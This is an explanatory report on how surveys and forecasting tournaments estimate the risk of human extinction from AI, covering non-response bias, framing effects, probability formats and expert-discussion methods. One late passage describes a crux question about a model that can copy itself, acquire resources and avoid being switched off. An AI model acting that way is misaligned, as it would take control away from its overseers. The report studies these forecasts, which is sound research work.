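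The comparison can therefore rule out a large bias caused by the wrong mix of men and women, regions or career stages, but not a bias caused by people's views on AI affecting whether they respond. Two researchers of the same age, at the same university and with the same number of citations may disagree about AI, and one may delete the invitation because of their views. Reweighting the sample by gender or region removes this bias only if, within each group, the decision to respond is unrelated to the person's views.

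The same figures also give some idea of which response ratios are realistic. People outside industry were more than 1.5 times as likely to respond as people in it, a larger gap than the 1.4 needed to bring the median below 5%. But a busy job or a high salary affects anyone's willingness to fill in a survey for $50, whereas views about extinction mainly affect the willingness of people who have guessed what the survey is about. So a ratio of 1.4 between more and less concerned researchers is possible but seems rather high, and a ratio of three seems very unlikely.

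### Respondents who had thought little about the subject

ESPAI also asked how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, "a great deal", which the survey explained as having a particular interest in the topic. Safety researchers would almost certainly have chosen it, so they can't have made up much more than a tenth of the sample.

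These enthusiasts could not have produced the 5% median on their own. Even if all of them gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%, removing them would still leave (58 − 10.3) / (100 − 10.3) ≈ 53% of the remaining respondents at 5% or more.

AI Impacts ran a stricter version of this test on the questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. It kept only respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in a few conversations at most. Their median estimate was also 5%. People with so little interest are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise the alarm, so this is good evidence that committed safety advocates did not create the result.

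The test is less informative about sceptics. Removing enthusiasts from a sample doesn't add the people who never entered it, and a researcher who has thought little about superintelligence may still regard the subject as science fiction and ignore the email.

The median is also not very sensitive to a change of opinion, because answers cluster on round numbers. On the HLMI question, a fifth of respondents gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and most of them presumably wrote exactly 5%. The share giving 5% or more could fall from 58% to just above 50% without moving the median. If answers to the extinction questions cluster in a similar way, the people who had thought little could be noticeably less worried than the rest and still have the same median. Comparing the share of each group above 5% or 10% would be a better test.

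There is some reason to expect such a difference. ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave somewhat higher estimates than the others, which fits the link between familiarity and concern reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* If the people who declined had thought even less about AI risk than the people who answered, they may have been less worried. An unchanged median among people with little interest in the subject would also mainly reflect their first impressions, which are weak evidence about the risk itself.

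### The researchers who refused

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, received the invitation, read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He also objects that some told respondents to assume HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He declined because of views that would probably have affected his answers. He compares the questions with those of previous years, so he may have known what the survey was about despite the vague invitation.

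Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspects that such surveys attract people who are junior or keen to be heard. The low response among highly cited researchers fits the first part of her guess, but seniority had little effect on the answers. Mitchell also points out that the list left out two conferences on AI ethics, a fault in the sampling frame that even a perfect response rate would not have fixed.

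Grace collected some evidence in 2024 on how common refusals like Dietterich's are, by giving non-respondents a link where they could explain why they had declined. Only 12 people used it, out of tens of thousands. Two of them said that one of their reasons was to prevent consequences they expected from such research, like support for slowing AI down or less attention to present-day problems. AI Impacts says this suggests that something like 10% of non-respondents might decline because of their opinions, though it thinks even that figure is unlikely.

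If 10% of non-respondents refused on principle, the effect would be modest. Suppose that all of them would have given less than 5%, and that the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. The share of researchers giving 5% or more would then be 0.58 × (1 − 0.85 × 0.1) ≈ 53%, and the median would still be 5%. The median would fall below 5% if more than about 16% refused on principle, and two people out of twelve is 17%. With so few replies, the true figure could easily be 3% or 40%, and the twelve who replied were themselves volunteers, so we can't tell from this evidence whether the median would fall below 5%.

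Critics also object that some of ESPAI's funding came from Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with effective altruism. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents to reduce bias. This reasonably answers the charge that she slanted the survey, but some researchers may still have declined because they distrust the people behind it. In 2022, Grace tried invitations with different logos and affiliations and saw no systematic effect on response rates, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

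She accepts that some non-response bias probably remains, and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the answers change. If half of a random group could be persuaded to respond, and 38% of those respondents still gave a probability of at least 10%, the limits for the whole group would narrow from 6–91% to 19–69%. More usefully, the organisers could see whether the extra respondents were less worried than the people who answer for $50.

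Grace's broader defence is that people used to assume nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and that the survey shows this is false. The views of the 15,000 who didn't respond can't overturn that finding, because about 1,000 researchers at leading venues gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance.

### Half of AI researchers, or half of respondents

When the results came out in January 2024, headlines reported that researchers think there is a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. As Scientific American notes, half of *respondents* gave a probability of 5% or more. People also often say that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction. This is close to the 48% found in the 2022 round, but that 48% was about 270 of the 559 people who answered the question about HLMI, and the survey was sent to more than 4,000.

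In the 2023 survey, 15% of the AI authors contacted took part, and 58% of those who answered gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. It might also be accurate to say that most AI researchers hold this view, but that assumes the people who declined have roughly the same views.

### A larger survey with a lower response rate

The University College London survey that Karanam described has more respondents than ESPAI but a much lower response rate. Its finding that few researchers name existential risk as their main worry is sometimes contrasted with ESPAI's results. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected 43,325 articles in four areas of AI, posted to the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. These had 165,226 authors. The team emailed a random 99,516 of them in summer 2024, sent two reminders and offered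 no payment.

| | ESPAI, 2023 | University College London, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 | 7,595 |
| Finished it | 2,650 | 5,318 |
| Responses counted | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Responses counted, as a share of emails sent | 14% | 4.3% |

The published response rates are not directly comparable. O'Donovan and colleagues' 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, while ESPAI's 15% counts people who answered at least one question and leaves out addresses that didn't work. Calculated the same way as the 7.6%, ESPAI's rate would be about 16%. O'Donovan and colleagues also analysed only completed surveys whose respondents had ticked a consent box, which excluded a fifth of the completed surveys.

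AI Impacts criticises the London survey for not being open about how it chose its population, but the 2026 paper now gives the subject categories and dates. The London survey's list has the advantage of breadth, since it includes scientists in other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it. But ESPAI clearly handled non-response better, because it paid people, sent more reminders and compared respondents with non-respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative of AI researchers.

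Having more respondents does not solve this. In the London survey, 9% thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, but 4.3% of those invited responded, so the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 0.4% to 96%, a wider range than ESPAI's.

The closest thing to an independent check on ESPAI's median is a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and others, which Grace and colleagues cite. Zhang's team used the same five outcomes and invited 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, of whom 524 (20%) took part. The respondents' median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. Opinion may have been different in 2019, but ESPAI's median was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, so the date does not obviously explain the lower figure. A true median of 2% or 3% among all the researchers invited in 2023 would not be very surprising.

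## Wording the question and asking for a probability

Even a survey with a perfect response rate could mislead, because two questions that mean almost the same thing can get very different answers. Researchers call a difference that comes from wording or format, rather than substance, a framing effect. Answers should often differ when the substance does. For example, extinction is less likely than an accident that kills fifty people, so a question about extinction should get lower probabilities.

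### The outcome

The ninth wave of LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included questions about AI disasters of two very different sizes. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people by then, the median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. A journalist could therefore accurately report that experts consider an AI disaster more likely than not or very unlikely, depending on which size of disaster the journalist meant.

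A high threshold also makes an expert's answer depend on how they expect society to respond. Some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Two experts who agree about how dangerous the technology is could still give different answers because one has more faith in governments.

The phrase "caused by AI" is vague too. For the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe of this size by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. Forecasters who attributed most of the total to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others considered the non-AI dangers substantial risks in their own right. If a terrorist group used a chatbot to help design a virus, the two groups might well disagree about whether AI caused the resulting catastrophe.

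ESPAI's extinction questions are ambiguous in a different way, because they combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI Impacts says it included disempowerment because it cares about anything that amounts to the end of humanity, even if people survive. It accepts that the answers don't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead. Some respondents commented that they had other outcomes in mind.

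Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The basic version gave "future AI advances" as the cause. The second replaced this phrase with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third kept the basic wording but added "within the next 100 years". Everyone also answered the question about the long-run impact of HLMI.

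| Version, 2023 | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| HLMI's impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

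Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction by all of them together. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Judging by the shares in the last column, this inconsistency seems to come mostly from rounding. Answers cluster on round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share giving at least 10% passes one half. That share was 47% for the broad question and 51% for the narrow one. With groups of this size, a gap of four percentage points could well be chance.

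The answers about HLMI are harder to explain. Fewer people gave at least 10%, and the mean was 9%, compared with about 14% for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. Yet the question assumes that HLMI exists, and its worst category includes outcomes other than extinction, both of which should, if anything, raise the probability. One possible reason is that respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, three of which were neutral or good. Someone who also has to assign a probability to "rapid growth in human flourishing" may assign less to extinction than someone who considers extinction alone.

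### The deadline and the conditions

Adding a 100-year deadline lowered the share of ESPAI respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% from 47% to 41%. A deadline should lower estimates, and this drop is probably too large to be chance, but the median didn't change. Perhaps most respondents think that if AI destroys humanity, it will do so within a century, or perhaps they paid little attention to the date.

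Dates mattered much more on LEAP. These are the median expert's estimates for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people:

| By | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The surveys may differ partly because LEAP's experts gave figures for several dates, which draws attention to the deadline, while each ESPAI respondent saw only one version of the question.

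"Slow" and "rapid" describe the state of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, which is far closer to superintelligence. The 10% is therefore a better starting point than the 2% for LEAP's view of what such systems might do. The 2% is not an estimate for a world without superintelligence, though, because the slow scenario doesn't rule it out later in the century.

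With several scenarios, the overall risk is a sum, and an analyst needs a probability for each scenario:

$P(\text{catastrophe}) = \sum_i P(\text{scenario}_i) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{scenario}_i)$

LEAP also has a moderate scenario. Suppose its risk by 2100 is 5%. A reader who gives slow, moderate and rapid progress 50%, 30% and 20% gets 0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 4.5%. A reader who reverses the weights for slow and rapid gets 6.9%. (This treats the panel's medians as if they were one person's beliefs, which is only an approximation.)

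A world in which AI progressed rapidly would probably differ in other ways too, such as in how much governments had tried to restrain it, and forecasters will have allowed for some of those differences. Slowing AI down would therefore not necessarily cut the risk from 10% to 2%. The institute claims only that the scenarios let it "partially" identify the extra risk from rapid progress. In their written reasons, though, both optimists and pessimists said that speed itself is dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt.

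### Years or probabilities, tasks or occupations

The best-tested effects of answer format are those in ESPAI's questions about when AI will reach various milestones. Each respondent gave three year-probability pairs. Grace and colleagues asked a randomly chosen half of the respondents in how many years there would be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI (the fixed-probabilities format). They asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years format).

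Both halves were describing the same belief. But when the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, the chance of HLMI reached 50% in 17 years for the half given fixed probabilities and in 34 years for the half given fixed years. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the survey's combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

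Grace and colleagues do not explain the gap, but one plausible cause is that fixed years make it easier to express doubt that HLMI will ever arrive. A researcher with that doubt can give low probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years, and the fitted curve will then put the 50% point far in the future. With fixed probabilities, the same researcher is asked for a date by which HLMI is 90% likely, and most people will presumably give one. Respondents could write "never", which the team recorded as 100 million years, but the format does not suggest that answer.

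In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) compared the two formats. They recruited 1,147 people online, who answered some of the same questions in both formats, several surveys apart. In simulations, the fixed-probabilities format needed fewer questions to measure forecasting skill. That is a good reason for organisers to use it when they want to identify good forecasters, but the result doesn't show whether 17 or 34 years is the better forecast.

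The choice between tasks and occupations made an even larger difference. ESPAI asked some respondents about HLMI, which is defined in terms of tasks, and others about the "full automation of labor", which applies the same standard to every occupation. The forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, although the two should arrive at about the same time because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The gap has been more than sixty years in every round since 2016.

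Wording may not be the only cause of this difference. Only respondents to the HLMI question were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. People asked about full automation had first forecast when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had then tried to think of one of the last jobs machines would take over. Someone who has just thought about jobs that are hard to automate will probably give a later date.

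The effect also changes estimates of risk. Suppose an expert thinks that AI this capable has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrives. An analyst who combines that estimate with the survey's dates gets a 5% risk by 2047 using the question about tasks, or by 2116 using the question about occupations.

Forecasts became earlier between 2022 and 2023, whichever question format is used for 2023. Even the later of the 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was earlier than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. A survey that repeats its wording exactly can detect a shift in opinion even if nobody knows which wording is best.

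Some respondents misunderstood the format. About 200 of the 2,752 people in the timing data gave lower probabilities of HLMI for later dates, which is impossible because the next 40 years include the next 20. In some cases the three numbers added up to 100%, so these people probably thought they had to divide 100% among the dates. Others typed a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years. The team deleted the impossible answers and converted the calendar years. These respondents were published AI researchers, so experts can have difficulty with probability questions too.

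### A share of the panel reported as a probability

One of LEAP's early questions had a less obvious flaw. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and estimated what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. Murphy and colleagues first reported these figures as probabilities, which made it seem that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance.

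A candidate's predicted vote share is different from their probability of winning. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. Readers easily mix up the two numbers. *Projecting Confidence* (2021) describes a survey experiment in which election forecasts stated as a probability of winning confused some potential voters.

On the LEAP question, let $q$ be an expert's probability of rapid progress, $a$ the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and $b$ the share that would choose it anyway if progress were not. The share the expert should expect is

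$qa + (1-q)b$

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress only a 5% chance but expects opinion to be divided whatever happens, with $a$ = 80% and $b$ = 20%. The expected share is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%. A colleague gives rapid progress a 25% chance and also sets $a$ at 80%, but trusts the panel to recognise slower progress, with $b$ = 4%. The expected share is again 23% (0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4%), so the two experts give the same answer even though the second thinks rapid progress is five times as likely.

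The best answer also depends on how the organisers score it. If they penalise the squared error, both experts should say 23%. If they penalise the absolute error, each should give their median estimate of the share, which is 20% for the first expert and 4% for the colleague.

After readers pointed out the problem, the institute changed its wording. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording also makes clear that panelists choose the closest of three scenarios, so progress well short of even the slow scenario would still count as "slow".

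The institute's design was sensible, because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and a vote by the panel gives the organisers something to score forecasts against. But correcting the report doesn't change how forecasters understood the question when they answered it. The scenario descriptions took up several pages, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading the question. The 23% therefore probably mixes forecasts of the vote with forecasts of progress, in unknown proportions. Analysts shouldn't use it to weight LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios.

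The mistake affects only this one of the 18 questions. The institute could have avoided it by first asking for each person's own probability of rapid progress, and then asking separately what share of the panel would agree.

### Percentages or "1 in X"

Karger and colleagues, who ran the 2022 tournament, found by far the largest framing effect in this field. Alongside the tournament, they surveyed 912 college graduates. Most were from Britain and the United States, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote about the results with the institute. When answering in percentages, the graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

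In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of events with their odds, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the blank in "a 1-in-X chance". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

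Since 2% is 1 in 50, the estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. With the second method, the typical graduate considered extinction from AI a third as likely as a random baby growing up to be president.

The follow-up introduced both the examples and the "1 in X" format, so we can't tell which caused the difference. To separate their effects, researchers would need to randomly assign respondents to four groups, with percentages and "1 in X" each tested with and without examples. Another group could see examples of fairly common events, such as a die landing on five, to test whether the rarity of the examples matters.

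Most of the graduates probably had no settled estimate before someone asked for one, so it would also be a mistake to treat the lower figure as what they really believed. Asking for a percentage encourages people to think of numbers between 1 and 99, and showing them a list of rare events encourages them to think of odds of one in millions.

Grace and colleagues mention the experiment as an extreme example of framing effects, though they think AI researchers' knowledge and quantitative training may protect them. AI Impacts argues that ESPAI's 5% median is very unlikely to stand for a much smaller probability. Someone who believed the probability was 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would naturally type 0 or 1, not 5. It would also be strange if "5%" meant less than 1% when so many other respondents wrote 10% or 50%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject had presumably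 met other examples of rare events, yet their estimates were at least as high as everyone else's.

The argument about whole numbers is weaker than it looks, because the college graduates' median for extinction from any cause was exactly 5% before it fell to 1 in 15 million. The last argument is better, although people who think a lot about AI risk may do so because they were already worried. On balance, experts seem unlikely to move anything like as far as the graduates did, but even a shift by a factor of 600, about a thousandth as large, would turn 5% into less than 0.01%. AI Impacts knew of no replication of the effect, with AI researchers or anyone else. ESPAI already assigns its questions at random, so a future round could settle the matter at little extra cost.

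Examples don't always change answers this much. When Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, half of the respondents saw an extra example of such research, on measuring and reducing bias. The two halves gave nearly the same answers. Respondents chose from five options running from "much less" to "much more", and an example presumably affects that kind of choice less than it affects a number they have just come up with.

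### Round numbers, zeros and very small probabilities

A respondent who writes 5% usually means something like "unlikely, but worth worrying about" and is rarely distinguishing 5% from 4% or 6%. The median of such rough answers can stay the same for years while opinion shifts, then suddenly double, so surveys should also publish the share of respondents whose answers exceed each of several thresholds.

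Rounding causes particular trouble near zero. In a poll of Americans by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, the most common estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. Many of those who answered 1% may have meant "almost certainly not", and would have given a far smaller number if the form had encouraged it. AI Impacts likewise suspects that many of ESPAI's 0% and 1% answers stand for tiny fractions of a percent. It notes that this doesn't affect the median and barely affects the mean. Rounding does greatly affect an average of odds, where 1% and 0.0001% are as far apart as 1% and 99%.

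Exact zeros are worse because, taken literally, a probability of 0% means that no evidence could ever change the person's mind. Zero odds multiplied by any amount of evidence are still zero. Few people can mean that about superintelligence, but even experienced forecasters sometimes answer 0%. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the 2022 tournament, counted between five and ten zeros on each of four extinction questions, or 3–6% of the answers. Superforecasters gave 25 of the 31 zeros, though they were only about half of the participants.

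The typical values in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* exclude answers of 0%. This makes the arithmetic possible, but it removes the most optimistic people from the sample. Replacing each zero with a small number keeps them in, but the analyst then decides how optimistic they are. The other answers don't suggest an obvious number to use, since the bottom 5% of non-zero estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 were at or below roughly one in a million. It would be better to ask anyone who enters 0% whether they mean less than 1 in 1,000, less than 1 in a million, or truly impossible.

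Fixed bands don't solve the problem unless the lowest ones are narrow. In ESPAI's question on whether AI will be able to explain its decisions truthfully, the lowest band was "very unlikely", meaning under 10%. That is fine for a question about software in 2028, but on a question about extinction it would group someone who estimates a 9% chance with someone who estimates one in a million. For a disaster on that scale, the difference could decide whether a costly precaution is worth taking.

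### Checks for a draft question

- State how many people must die, or what losing power would mean, and by what date. Ask about extinction and disempowerment separately, and say whether a disaster counts if AI only contributed to it.
- If the question has a condition, ask the same people how likely the condition is.
- Make sure that the number is a probability of the event itself. If scoring requires a forecast of other people's votes, ask for it separately.
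- Repeat each answer back in another form before accepting it: "You entered 2%, which is 1 in 50. Is that what you meant?"
- Allow "never" and decimals, and follow up on every 0%.
- Where two wordings seem equally good, randomly assign them and publish both results. Keep both in later rounds.
- Watch a few people from the target group answer the draft while they explain aloud what they think it means, as AI Impacts did with ESPAI's questions.

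## Having experts exchange arguments before they answer

Even a clearly worded survey question can get poorly informed answers, because respondents rely on what they already know. Many AI experts have never heard the main arguments about losing control of AI, and many safety researchers have probably never had to defend those arguments to a sceptic with a good forecasting record. In several procedures, experts therefore compare their reasons and revise their estimates before anyone combines the numbers.

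Discussion has a cost, though. Averaging many estimates helps because people's errors partly cancel, and errors that people pick up from one another don't. If each of $n$ experts has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is

$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \dfrac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$

The average of 20 independent experts' estimates has 5% of the variance of one expert's estimate. If discussion raises the correlation between their estimates to 0.5, that figure rises to about 53%. Discussion is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the individual estimates enough to compensate.

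### Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield method

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi technique during the Cold War. It usually works like this:

1. Each expert privately gives an estimate and the reasons for it.
2. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the estimates and reasons, without names.
3. The experts revise their estimates or keep them, and those far from the middle explain why.
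4. The organiser repeats the process until the answers stop moving much, then reports the median and the spread.

Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to contradict a famous one, and nobody has to back down in public. But the experts can still defer to the median. Suppose five of them start at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%, and each moves halfway to the median of 5%, giving 3%, 3.5%, 5%, 7.5% and 22.5%. The range has halved and the mean has fallen from 11.6% to 8.3%, even though nobody has offered an argument. If only the person at 40% had noticed a real danger, the second round of estimates is worse than the first. It therefore helps to check whether the people who moved can say what changed their minds.

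IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first investigate the question alone and give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, in that order, because people who start with a best guess tend to set their limits too close to it. They then see one another's answers under code names and discuss the differences with a facilitator, who draws out evidence and looks for differences in how they read the question. Each expert then makes a second estimate in private, and the organiser combines these, usually by taking the mean. Since nobody has to agree, there is less pressure towards a false consensus than in an ordinary meeting. However, a confident talker can still sway the others during the discussion, and code names do little to hide who gave which answer among colleagues who know each other's views.

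The Sheffield method asks experts to agree on one probability distribution. They read the same file of evidence and privately write down their judgements, which the facilitator then shows to the group. After they debate the differences, the facilitator asks them to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. This makes compromise easier, because the experts don't have to give up their own opinions, and it gives a decision-maker a single answer with reasons. The method also carries the greatest risk of false consensus, because the final distribution may reflect who was most stubborn. On superintelligence, a group containing one expert at 0.1% and another at 50% might settle on 5%, which neither of them believes. Whoever publishes the result should therefore include the initial private judgements.

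Researchers have rarely used any of these procedures on existential risk. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 66 sources that estimate the probability of existential disasters. Every source that discussed AI risk relied at least partly on subjective opinion, mostly through simple averages of survey answers. Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of Delphi and similar methods, but warn that members of a close-knit field may share biases before any discussion begins, which anonymity can't remove.

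### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, resembled IDEA but was much longer and paid people to persuade each other. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate, and the other 15 studied long-run risks in general.

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, describes its four stages in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged the two kinds of team, and the members argued and revised again. Finally, each team saw the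 other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Everyone forecast the main extinction risks and a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this and together wrote more than five million words, according to Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

The organisers could reward accuracy on the short-run questions by setting money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. A bonus payable in 2100 would not motivate anyone, so for the long-run questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting another group's answers. Tetlock and colleagues (2022) propose this method in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* for topics that are hard to score objectively. In an experiment that Karger describes, 1,500 members of the public answered questions that would soon resolve. Those paid for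 correctly predicting superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as those paid for correctly predicting events, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. However, if the target group shares a mistake about superintelligence, reciprocal scoring rewards people for repeating it.

The tournament's published medians come mainly from a separate question that asked participants for their own beliefs and offered no such reward. The organisers also gave cash prizes to participants whose teammates voted their explanations most useful.

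In the private first round, the median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. After four months, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6 only because the experts' median halved. The superforecasters' median also fell, which moved it slightly further from the experts' original figure. The experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times in the first round.

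Even this small change may not be due to persuasion. Karger suggests that news about AI safety during those months could have reassured the experts. Dropout is another possible cause. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, noted that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. If AI experts left at the same rate as other experts, only about 16 of the 32 remained. The median for so few people can fall because the more worried ones leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Karger calls the dropout a big problem for measuring changes in belief. He is less concerned about the final medians, because the people who stayed hardly changed their forecasts and those who left probably wouldn't have changed theirs much either.

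The experts were also an unusual group. The organisers contacted universities, companies and institutes, but they also advertised on blogs and Twitter, and posted *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to the tournament's report, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism has done a great deal to spread concern about AI, so the experts' estimates may be higher than those of AI specialists in general. Karger accepts that the experts were a "convenience sample". Three superforecasters told him they were declining to take part because they didn't think the risks were real, and their absence may have made the superforecasters' median slightly too high.

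The quality of debate varied a lot. Karger remembers some excellent exchanges and others like "two 10-year-olds arguing". In some unproductive exchanges, an expert would cite the risk estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that this was just one philosopher's opinion. One participant complained in a comment on the announcement that replies often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten everything except what was in their own notes. They also complained that their teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Delphi uses anonymity to prevent deference, but anonymity seems to have made this participant less willing to engage.

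Experts and superforecasters gave nearly identical estimates, about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where there is a long record. Their forecasts of AI progress were also fairly close, with the experts expecting advanced AI by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. They disagreed mostly about what advanced AI would do to the world, which past events can't settle. For example, the AI experts gave a 25% chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave only 2–3%.

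### Twenty-two people and one subject

One objection to the tournament was that people had to cover too many subjects to argue properly about any of them. So in April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration (a joint project between people who disagree) on AI alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports the results.

The organisers chose 11 people for each side based on their views. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had given very low estimates in the tournament. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. The two medians therefore don't measure how common either view is, though this selection worked well for finding capable advocates.

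Participants spent eight weeks reading, discussing online and holding video calls, some with outside experts. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Participants estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that leaves the human population tiny or destitute for a million years. The table compares their estimates with the tournament's figures for AI, which cover extinction only.

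| | Less worried group, before and after | More worried group, before and after | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of the groups' odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | 0.5%, then 0.38% | 6%, then 3% | 5.5, then 2.6 | 13, then 8 |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | 0.1%, then 0.12% | 25%, then 20% | 24.9, then 19.9 | 333, then 208 |

The concerned group had only 11 people, so a couple of them changing their minds could have produced its five-point fall. Several participants attributed their revisions to events in AI that spring rather than to the arguments they had heard.

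### The questions that best explained the gap

Much of the work went into finding "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. Participants considered about 40, most of which would resolve by 2030. For each one, they said how likely the event was and what their estimate of the risk would be if it happened.

A good crux has to be both relevant and uncertain. The institute's data files, *adversarial collab*, give the example of someone who puts the risk from AI at 3% and would still say 3% after a cyberattack that injured or killed a hundred people. The cyberattack question has no value for this person. A relevant question can also have little value if the answer seems obvious. The sceptics said they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body found that a model could copy itself, acquire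 resources and avoid being switched off. But they gave only about a 1% chance of such a finding.

Even so, this was the question most likely to bring the two groups together. The sceptics will become more worried if METR makes the finding, and the concerned group will become less worried if years pass without it. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, even one of the best cruxes should close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

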